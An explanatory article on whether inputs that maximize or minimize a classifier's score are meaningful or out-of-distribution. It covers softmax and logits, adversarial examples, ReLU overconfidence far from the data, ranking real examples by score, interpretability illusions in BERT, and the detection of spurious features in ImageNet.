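# Are the inputs that drive a classifier's score to its extremes meaningful or out-of-distribution?

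## Classifier scores and what lies at their two ends

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To find out what a trained classifier has learned, researchers often look for inputs that make one of these scores as high or as low as possible. Such an input is sometimes a good picture of the thing the class is named after, and sometimes coloured static that no camera would produce. The static is probably out-of-distribution, which means that it is very improbable under the data distribution (the probabilities with which inputs of the kind used in training occur). This definition does not depend on whether a person can recognize anything in the input. When an input is out-of-distribution,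 it is unclear how much it reveals about how the classifier handles ordinary pictures.

### From logits to probabilities

The raw number for a class is its logit. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a small example: a classifier with the classes cat, chicken and dog gives an image the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Chicken wins, but these are not probabilities. They sum to 3.5, and nothing prevents a logit from being negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

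$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The order of the classes stays the same. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable.

The logit margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. In the example, it is 1.2 for chicken, −1.2 for cat and −1.9 for dog. The classifier predicts the class with a positive margin. With $q$ classes, a class with margin $m$ has a probability of at least $1/(1+(q-1)e^{-m})$, so a margin of 10 among a thousand classes gives a probability above 95%.

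### The level that training leaves open

Adding 100 to every logit in the example gives 101.0, 102.2 and 100.3. Each exponential grows by the same factor, $e^{100}$, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities are still 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. This property is called shift invariance. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the shift doesn't change the loss either. If the image is a chicken, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the three logits are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. These sum to zero, so the loss pushes the chicken logit up and the other two down by the same total amount, with no push on all three together. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows that the curvature of the loss is also zero along a common shift.

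The absolute level of the logits depends partly on the starting weights and partly on any penalty on the size of the weights. *Softmax regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, points out that in the two-class case infinitely many weight settings give identical predictions, and that such a penalty selects one of them. In a deep network, the level also depends on the features that the earlier layers form.

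This matters when someone ranks inputs by a single logit. Suppose one image gets the logits 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0, and another gets 3.0, −2.0 and −2.0. The first image has the higher logit for the first class but the lower probability, 51% against 99%. "The highest-scoring input" is therefore ambiguous unless the score is specified as the logit or the probability.

In some classifiers, adding the same constant to every logit changes the probabilities. Where several labels can apply to one input, designers usually give each label its own yes-or-no probability, so a logit of 0 always means 50%. Some models squash their logits before the softmax, replacing $z$ with $s\tanh(z/s)$, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows that this breaks shift invariance. With $s = 30$, logits of 0 and 10 are 9.6 apart after squashing, but if 30 is added to both first, they are 3.3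 apart.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a quantity can still carry information about the image even when training puts no pressure on it. They trained an image generator to reconstruct a photograph from the full vector of logits that a classifier had computed for it. The reconstructions were surprisingly good, with colours, textures and backgrounds mostly intact. They then changed the logits and looked at how the picture changed.

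One of the classifiers was adversarially trained, or robust, meaning it was trained to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an input to mislead it. For this classifier, adding a constant between −0.30 and 0.30 to every logit mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. It also had small effects on shape (in a hockey scene, three players merged into one at the larger shifts). Multiplying all the logits by factors from about a half to about two also changed contrast and sharpness, and almost nothing else. This is more surprising because scaling, unlike shifting, changes the probabilities and the training loss. The effects were less neat for the ordinary classifier. Shifts altered some colours, and large negative shifts suppressed content. Scaling also changed some of the content, such as the shape of a coral reef.

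Some of this effect could come from the generator, since a reconstruction depends on it as well as on the classifier. Teterwak and colleagues therefore ran a second test without the generator. They brightened or darkened photographs directly and computed, for each one, the constant that best mapped the new logits back to the original ones. This constant rose steadily with brightness for the robust classifier, but rose and then fell for the ordinary one. The link between the level of the logits and the look of the image thus seems real, at least in the robust network, even though the loss does not require it. A search for the input with the highest possible logit may therefore partly optimize contrast or brightness for that network, which need not make the class any more probable.

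The overall level of the logits can also carry information about how familiar an input is. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit than unfamiliar ones, while unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher logits for the classes that did not win. This tendency was found in samples from existing datasets and may not hold for an input built to score high. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits as a measure of how probable the input itself is. Adding the same constant to every logit changes this measure, though it leaves the class probabilities unchanged. An ordinary classifier is not trained to make this measure reflect the probability of the input.

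### What a very low score means

With two classes the low end is simple. The softmax formula reduces to $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$, in which only the difference between the two logits appears. If that difference serves as the single score, the inputs that drive it lowest are the ones that the model assigns most firmly to the other class. The bottom of a spam score is the most innocent-looking email. (This holds for the difference. Either logit on its own can still drop because the common level dropped.)

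In a classifier with a thousand classes, a low logit for "lion" indicates at most that the input is not a lion. A container ship, a blank wall and a page of text can all fit that description without having anything else in common. A low logit doesn't always indicate even that, because the probability of "lion" also depends on the other logits. If the lion logit is −8 and every other logit is −20, the classifier still gives "lion" a probability above 99%.

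Even so, the lowest-scoring inputs are not necessarily random. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studied units that respond to the absence of something. In its simplest trained example, a small network had to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The patches that most activated the "no green pixel" output showed only those other colours, which doesn't help explain what the output detects. The patch that activated it least was the green pixel. The low end of the "green pixel" output was less informative, because red pixels lowered that output even though red carries no information about the class.

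The same group also tested networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each channel in the last layer before the class scores, they took the 100 images that excited it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In one network, VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, and the patch that excited the channel least lowered it to 0.94. The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer (from −0.14 to −0.18 with a random patch and to −0.24 with the least exciting one). For channels that mattered for a particular class, the least exciting patches often came from a closely related class, such as a Leonberger for a channel that helped to recognize Border Collies. Hesse and colleagues show three such cases but did not count how often this happens, and they studied internal channels, not class logits. But a logit is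 typically a weighted sum of such channels, so some similar effect probably carries over.

A study of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques offers a comparison. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a network fitted to recordings from single neurons to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. A language model described what the 15 most exciting and the 15 least exciting photographs had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions. The network predicted that pictures made from the "least exciting" description would drive 97.6% of neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images. In V1, the first cortical stage, this was true of only 56% of neurons, although descriptions of the high end worked for more than 96% in both areas. The low end seems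 to have a theme that can be put into words for some units but not others.

### Three kinds of extreme input

In the literature, "the input that maximizes the score" has three different meanings, depending on which set of inputs the maximum is over.

An extreme real example is the highest- or lowest-scoring item in an existing dataset, found by scoring every item and sorting. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a 2019 survey, describes the common practice of looking at the top nine images for a unit, and warns that all nine may show only one of several kinds of feature the unit responds to.

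An unconstrained optimum is the input that scores highest among all possible inputs, which for images means every possible setting of the pixels. Researchers search for it by activation maximization, which changes an input step by step to raise the chosen logit. The term "unconstrained" is slightly loose, since most versions include a mild constraint. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026), for example, maximizes $z_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, the logit of class $c$ minus a penalty that keeps pixel values small. The penalty does nothing in particular to make the image look like a photograph.

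An optimum under a generative prior is the result of a search that uses a model of realistic inputs to stay close to the data distribution, for instance by restricting the search to images that a generator can produce.

A classifier can give equally high scores to realistic and unrealistic images. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, optimized images of handwritten digits in three ways, using a plain penalty, a model of how probable an image is, or a generator. Their network classified every image with full certainty, but only the last two methods produced sharp, realistic digits.

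### Realistic, recognizable, faithful

Is the input realistic, meaning reasonably probable under the data distribution? Can a person recognize what it shows? Does it reflect what the model has learned? The last property is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model treats ordinary inputs. In practice, the three answers can differ for the same input, so a picture that looks nice may still be unrealistic or unfaithful.

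In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell the sex of diabetic patients from photographs of the retina. They first matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar control. The network was right for 69% of the patients' images held back from training. Ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance, according to an earlier experiment that the paper cites. The photographs with the highest and lowest scores are therefore all of real retinas, and there is a real difference between the two groups that experts cannot name.

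Recognizing an image does not tell a person how the classifier treats it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generator to make 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers gave high probability to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The images did not always look natural, yet the 60 participants who chose between the two labels largely agreed with one another. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the images made with it. The average had to be near 50% because the two classifiers assigned different labels and participants had to pick one, so each choice matched exactly one classifier. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. They matched participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants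 agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

An input can also be meaningless to people and still be faithful to the dataset. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked 95% of the pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their networks still made confident predictions from the remaining pixels, in which people could make out nothing. Although a mostly blank image is unrealistic, those pixels came unaltered from the original photographs, and Carter and colleagues showed that such patterns are enough for high accuracy on the benchmark's test images. The networks had learned real patterns in the dataset that have little to do with the features that define a ship or any other class.

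The opposite failure is harder to notice because the picture looks right. Montavon and colleagues warn that when the prior (the model of realistic images) is too strong, the search in effect maximizes realism alone and produces a good-looking, typical image that hides the classifier's faults. To check a classifier, they suggest a weaker prior, such as one that only favours natural colours.

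## Why the highest-scoring input is usually far from the data

To sort pictures into lions and tigers, a model has to learn what separates the two, but not what a lion looks like. The first is p(class | input), the probability of each class for a given input, and the second is p(input | class), how often each possible input occurs among members of the class. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call a model discriminative if it learns p(class | input) directly. A generative model learns how inputs and classes occur together, then calculates p(class | input) with Bayes' rule.

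Ordinary image classifiers are discriminative, which has a practical advantage. Ng and Jordan showed that, with enough data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, its generative counterpart, although naive Bayes may need far fewer examples to get close to its own limiting error rate. But a discriminative classifier models only p(class | input), which contains no information about how common the input is. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, gives the example of human height. Almost no man is three metres tall, yet a three-metre human would be even more certain to be a man than a two-metre one.

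### Two bell curves

The height example can be made exact. Take two equally common classes on a line, A centred at −1 and B centred at +1, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. The log-odds of B (the logarithm of its probability divided by A's) are

$$\log\frac{p(B\mid x)}{p(A\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

Logistic regression treats a weighted sum of the inputs as the log-odds, its single logit, and learns this line if it gets enough data. An input at the centre of B, x = 1, has a logit of 2 and an 88% probability of belonging to B. At x = 6, the logit is 12 and the probability is 99.9994%, even though the curve for B has fallen to about 4 millionths of its peak. The logit is high because it depends only on the ratio between the two curves, and the curve for A has fallen much further, to about 2 hundred-billionths of its peak.

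The classifier would be right to label an input at x = 6 as B, assuming the bell curves hold that far out, which no ordinary sample could confirm. A generative classifier with the same two curves would compute the same score, 2x, but it would also have the densities, so someone could check them and see that x = 6 hardly ever occurs.

The same happens at the low end. At x = −6 the logit is −12, but the curve for A is at 4 millionths of its peak, so the input that looks least like B is not a typical A.

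The logit keeps rising with x, so there is no highest-scoring input here. Among a thousand real examples drawn from B, however, the largest x is typically about 4.2, which gives a logit of 8.4. Among a million, the largest logit is typically only about 11.7.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes the same situation for images. A discriminative model divides the whole input space among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the part the training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a very confident label even if it is far from any natural image. A model that also estimated p(input) could flag such an image as improbable. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues point out in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) that multiplying p(class | input) by p(input) favours realistic images of the class.

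### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

An image can leave the data in many more directions than a point on a line. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each lies between −1 and 1, and the logit is a weighted sum in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If the values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the standard deviation of the logit is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01\times 0.5\approx 1.9$$

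It is this small because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The largest possible logit is 150,528 × 0.01, or about 1,505, which is nearly 800 standard deviations from the mean. The input that reaches it is 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever the weight is negative. Reversing every sign in that input gives the minimum, about −1,505.

This input is only about twice as far from a mid-grey image as a typical input is (388, against about 194). It is improbable because each of its 150,528 values has the same sign as its weight. Much smaller changes also work if they match the signs of the weights. Moving every value by one step of an 8-bit image (2/255 on this scale) in the direction of its weight raises the logit by 11.8, or six standard deviations, and nobody would see the difference. The same steps in random directions typically change the logit by about 0.03.

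Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If no input value may change by more than ε, the change that raises the score most is ε times the sign of each weight. This raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. They also trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. The pattern of weight signs, which drives its score to the extreme, had no recognizable relationship to 3s or 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 along that pattern, in the direction that opposes the correct label, raised the error rate to 99%.

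Real pixels are not independent, which can make the logit's standard deviation much larger or smaller than 1.9. The variance of the logit is $w^\top\Sigma w$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the values vary together. Suppose each image consisted of 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with all the values in a patch equal. If the weights within each patch also share a sign, the standard deviation rises to about 54, and the maximum is 28 standard deviations from the mean. If half the weights in each patch are positive and half negative, their contributions cancel and the logit never varies, but the highest possible logit is still 1,505. If instead all 150,528 values rise and fall together and every weight is positive, the logit only measures brightness. Its standard deviation is then about 753, and the maximum is a plain white image just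 two standard deviations from the mean.

Natural images are somewhere in between. Nearby pixels tend to be similar, and *Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) gives the usual rule that the power in an image falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency. Images therefore have about a hundredth of the variance along a pattern of weights that is ten times finer. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows a similar decline in CIFAR-10. The decline isn't visible in single pixels. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reports that these have comparable variances across face photographs, while the variances of whole patterns of pixels fall off roughly as a power law. For CIFAR-10, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measured an exponent of −1.35 between the 11th and the 200th strongest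 pattern, so the 200th has about a fiftieth of the variance of the 11th.

The limits on pixel values constrain all these patterns much more equally. A fine-grained pattern can span the full range from black to white, just as a smooth one can, even though photographs contain very little of it. This is probably one reason searches for a high score so often end in static. Training images also vary little along fine-grained patterns, so they barely constrain the corresponding weights.

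Even well-chosen weights may not resemble the class. Suppose one pixel records a signal plus glare, and a second records only the glare. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are +1 and −1. Its highest-scoring input has a bright first pixel and a black second one, even though the second pixel has nothing to do with the class. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix corrects this, giving a pattern with zero at the second pixel. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this correction to brain scans, because the raw weights reflect correlations among the inputs as well as the activity of interest.

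It is less clear how much of this arithmetic carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called that explanation generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested it by computing exactly where a network's linear pieces begin and end along a line from an image. The image and its adversarial version lay in different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. A linear approximation around the image therefore describes the network poorly along that line, though a deep network can still add up thousands of small changes.

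### ReLU networks far from the data

Many deep networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network assign some class a probability close to 1.

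The proof is short. For a fixed set of active units the network is just a linear function plus a constant, so it divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, with one such function in each. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward in a straight line. It cannot return to a region that it has left, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the logit of class $k$ is

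$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ within a region, and it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. "Almost any" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly. The result covers convolutional and residual networks, and networks with average or max pooling. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but the input then just has to move further out to reach high confidence.

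Under the theorem, the winning class's margin grows without limit, and the losing classes' margins fall without limit. The theorem doesn't determine which class wins. It also doesn't show that the winning logit rises, since a class also wins if its logit falls more slowly than the others.

The proof does not cover the smooth units that many newer networks use in place of ReLUs, but those networks may behave similarly. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested a network of GELUs, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU grows on one side and flattens out on the other.

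Layer normalization makes more difference. It rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying its input by a large number has little effect. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such operation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets make the expected output unbounded. As predicted, when they fitted small networks to simple curves, the ordinary networks continued in a straight line beyond the data and the normalized ones levelled off. They also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since some weight settings that fit the training data equally well have unbounded outputs even with layer normalization. A bounded score can still have its maximum far from the data.

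Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white and so nobody can multiply an image by an arbitrarily large number. Within these limits a highest score exists, but it might be modest. To check, they multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. To make the images valid again, they then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum. At a factor of 8.1, this makes about 88% of the values as bright as possible. On the resulting images, ordinary networks trained on four datasets still gave a confidence above 95% in at least 98.7% of cases.

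They also ran a search that stayed within the valid range, starting from smoothed noise and changing each value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence in the top class. The last column is for networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to be maximally unsure about noise and everything near it. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

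| Trained on | Test images | Noise | Noise after search | Noise after search, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 1.3% |

The special training worked well near the noise and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images, but the theorem still applied. The MNIST network became 99.9% confident when the noise was multiplied by a large enough number, though the median factor needed was now 3 × 10¹⁵. For CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9, the same as without the special training.

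### When a high score stays near the data

In the table, unaltered noise gets lower confidence than test images, and the search raises that confidence to 100%. These results show that an input with an extreme score can lie far from the data. They don't show that inputs far from the data generally score high, or that high-scoring inputs are generally far from the data. In the example with two bell curves, about one draw in ten from B gets a probability above 99%, and nearly all of those draws are unremarkable.

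Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions usually become less extreme on unfamiliar inputs. They tested networks on eight datasets with shifted inputs, such as sketches in place of photographs, or reviews from a different source. The easier it was to tell the shifted inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is how common each class was in training. This seems to happen because the later layers respond mainly to combinations of features that occur in training. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals there, so the constants built into the network dominate. Kang and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the exceptions. Their finding is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks, since most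 shifted inputs are not inputs scaled up by an enormous factor, and a search for an extreme score deliberately picks out exceptions.

Whether the extreme stays close also depends on the other classes. Change the bell curves so that B keeps its standard deviation of 1 while A has a standard deviation of 2. The log-odds are now

$$\frac{(x+1)^2}{8}-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2}+\log 2$$

and they have a maximum of 1.36 at x = 1.67, where the curve for B is still at 80% of its peak. The highest-scoring input is an ordinary member of B. Inputs further to the right score lower because A, being wider, is more likely to produce them. The low end still leaves the data, and now it does so on both sides: at x = 10 the log-odds are about −25. An extreme can thus be meaningful at one end and not at the other. (A classifier has to be flexible enough to learn this curve; a straight line in x can't bend back.) More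 generally, a class whose neighbours surround it, like "medium" between "small" and "large", gives the model a reason to lower the score on every side.

Tight limits on a few inputs also help. If x in the original example cannot exceed 2, the highest logit is 4, at x = 2, where the curve for B is at 61% of its peak. With 150,528 inputs, such limits help much less, because no single value needs to be unusual.

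Some models are designed so that their scores fall off far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these functions vanish far from all the examples, where every class gets nearly the same probability. So if a logit is positive anywhere, its maximum lies within a limited distance of the training data.

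Training can produce something similar in ordinary networks. Augustin, Meinke and Hein, in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined adversarial training on the usual images with training to stay unsure around unrelated ones. They then altered unfamiliar images slightly to raise the network's confidence, and counted how often a familiar image still got higher confidence than an altered one. For CIFAR-10 this was 1.6% of pairs with an ordinary network, 57.4% with adversarial training alone, and 84.3% with the combination. The network with combined training had an accuracy of 93.5%, against 96.2% for the ordinary network. Its confidence usually became high only after recognizable features of the class had appeared in the image.

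*Classifiers as generators*, a blog post, explains why maximizing the ordinary class probability can work against realism even if the logits are trained to reflect how probable the input is. The logarithm of the class probability is the logit of the class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. The search can therefore raise the score by lowering the second term, which is the one that could indicate realism. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* adds a second objective that trains this term to reflect how probable the input is. The resulting model rated images from its own dataset as more probable than images from four other sources in 65% to 75% of pairs, where chance is 50%. In a harder test by Augustin and colleagues, which used confidence and a deliberate search, the figure for that model was 14.6%.

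Even under a perfect model of the data, the most probable input need not resemble a typical one. For example, if an image consists of 150,528 independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the density is highest at a uniform mid-grey image. Yet practically every sample is far from that image, at a distance between 192 and 196.

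## Ranking real examples from lowest to highest score

The simplest way to avoid inputs that look like static is to score inputs that already exist. In a collection of photographs, even the highest- and lowest-scoring items are photographs. They may be unusual, but they are rarely as far from the data as the result of an unconstrained search. The method needs only one run of the classifier per image and a sort, but somebody then has to work out what the images at each end have in common, and it is easy to get this wrong.

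### The procedure

The logit, the probability and the margin can rank the same images differently, so one first chooses which to sort by. One then scores every item in a held-out dataset, because a network may give an unusually high score to a training image it has memorized. Looking at both tails, perhaps 20 images from each, and at samples from the bands in between should suggest a hypothesis, such as "the lion logit responds to manes". To test the hypothesis, one asks somebody who has not seen the scores to use it to predict which of a set of new images score high.

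The choice of bands matters when a class is rare. If a thousand classes are equally common, one image in a thousand shows a lion, so at most 1% of the top tenth of the ranking are lions. A person who draws 20 images from each tenth will probably see no lion. Bands of equal width in score, or bands that narrow towards the top, work better. Images with a margin near zero are also worth including, because a small change in their logits would change the classifier's answer.

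### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the top-ranked examples can be misleading because they depend on the dataset. They ranked sentences by how strongly each one activated a single neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones reported events and began with a date, and among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. If they had ranked only the Quora questions, they might have called it a song neuron.

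Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. The pattern usually depended on the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the top-ranked sets for these directions. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

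The illusion arises partly because each dataset covers a narrow range of language. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy from BERT's activations alone, so the top sentences from different datasets come from different regions of activation space. Another reason is that BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, which tend to share a topic. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. Outliers explain only part of the effect. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them.

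BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning, but finding them required looking beyond the ten sentences with the highest activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, the count moved in the same direction in all four datasets, still far more than expected by chance. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

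A class logit is probably less prone to this illusion than an arbitrary neuron, because training ties it to a label. If the top images for "lion" all show lions, the label explains what they have in common, but the images can still mislead us about which other details raise the score. When they all show a male lion in dry grass, the grass may be raising the score, or lion photographs in that collection may just tend to include it. A second collection with lions in zoos would help to separate the two explanations.

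### Sampling the whole range

Researchers still commonly explain the internal units of vision models using the images that activate them most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach as showing these images to a language model, sometimes with the inactive regions hidden or a heat map on top. This may not be enough, because lower activations can have a different meaning. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the best label for a unit changes with the range of activations examined. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, likewise found that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them.

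The second reason is that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, according to Oikarinen and Weng. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a similar test that masked one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classification stage. Masking the highest range changed the network's predictions about as much as masking lower ranges.

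Much of the newer work on sampling by band concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature is easier to interpret than a neuron. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had one language model explain each feature from 40 short texts that activated it. A language model was then asked to use the explanation to predict which other texts activated the feature and which did not.

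When the 40 texts all came from the top, the explanations were concise and specific but often did not cover the rest of the range. Taking texts from every tenth of the range sometimes gave explanations too broad to be useful. Random sampling from all the active texts covered more kinds of text but sometimes covered the top ones less well. A person who ranks images by a logit faces the same trade-off, and could describe the top and the middle separately before looking for one description that fits both. *SAGE* (2025) partly does this by keeping several hypotheses about a feature and refining them in repeated tests, since one feature can respond to several distinct patterns.

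Scoring the explanations on new texts is only a partial solution, because the scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations for about 250 features at a time in two language models, varying one part of the procedure at a time. Across four text collections, the smaller model's average score on a test like the one above ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, where 0.5 is chance, but the scores of individual features changed a lot. When the group redrew the example texts from the same collection, the ten best-explained features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict on three of the four tests. Rewording the explanation made much less difference on those tests. A feature specific to, say, computer code might legitimately score differently across collections, but that can't explain the disagreement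 between random draws, or much of the disagreement between two collections of general web text. It is therefore worth repeating the whole procedure with a fresh sample before trusting its results for any single unit or class.

### Graffiti and freight cars

The top of a ranking can still be very useful if someone follows it up with a proper test. A spurious feature raises a class score because it appeared alongside the class in training, even though it isn't part of the class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all thousand ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which are enough on their own to make a classifier predict the class.

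They did not rank images by the whole logit, which would probably have favoured clear views of the class object. A logit is a weighted sum of the values in the network's last hidden layer, 2,048 of them in this case. For the training images of class $k$, Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis to find uncorrelated directions along which the weighted values vary most. This splits the logit into a constant and one contribution from each direction:

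$$f_k(x)=c_k+\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

They then ranked the class's training images by a single contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. For "hummingbird", the top images for the second component showed a bird feeder. Feeders were clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% showed part of one.

A researcher looked at ten components for each class. Each component came with its five top training images, heat maps showing where in each image the contribution came from, and a synthetic picture that the group had made by altering a plain grey image to increase the component. The group used an adversarially trained network because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise at this step. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing,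 and the heat maps mostly missed the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and gave 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 classes.

The training images alone could not show that a feeder is harmful, since they normally contain a hummingbird too. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used the same component to rank the 9 million photographs in another collection, OpenImages. From the top 625 that their classifier assigned to the class, they kept those that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to it but that did not show the class object. This left 179 photographs for "freight car", where the feature was graffiti, and 77 for "hummingbird". Many of the 77 showed red flowers, because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders. The classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although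 "bee" is one of the thousand classes.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed most of this. ImageNet's test images contain hardly any graffiti without a freight car, so a classifier loses no accuracy on them by relying on graffiti to identify freight cars.

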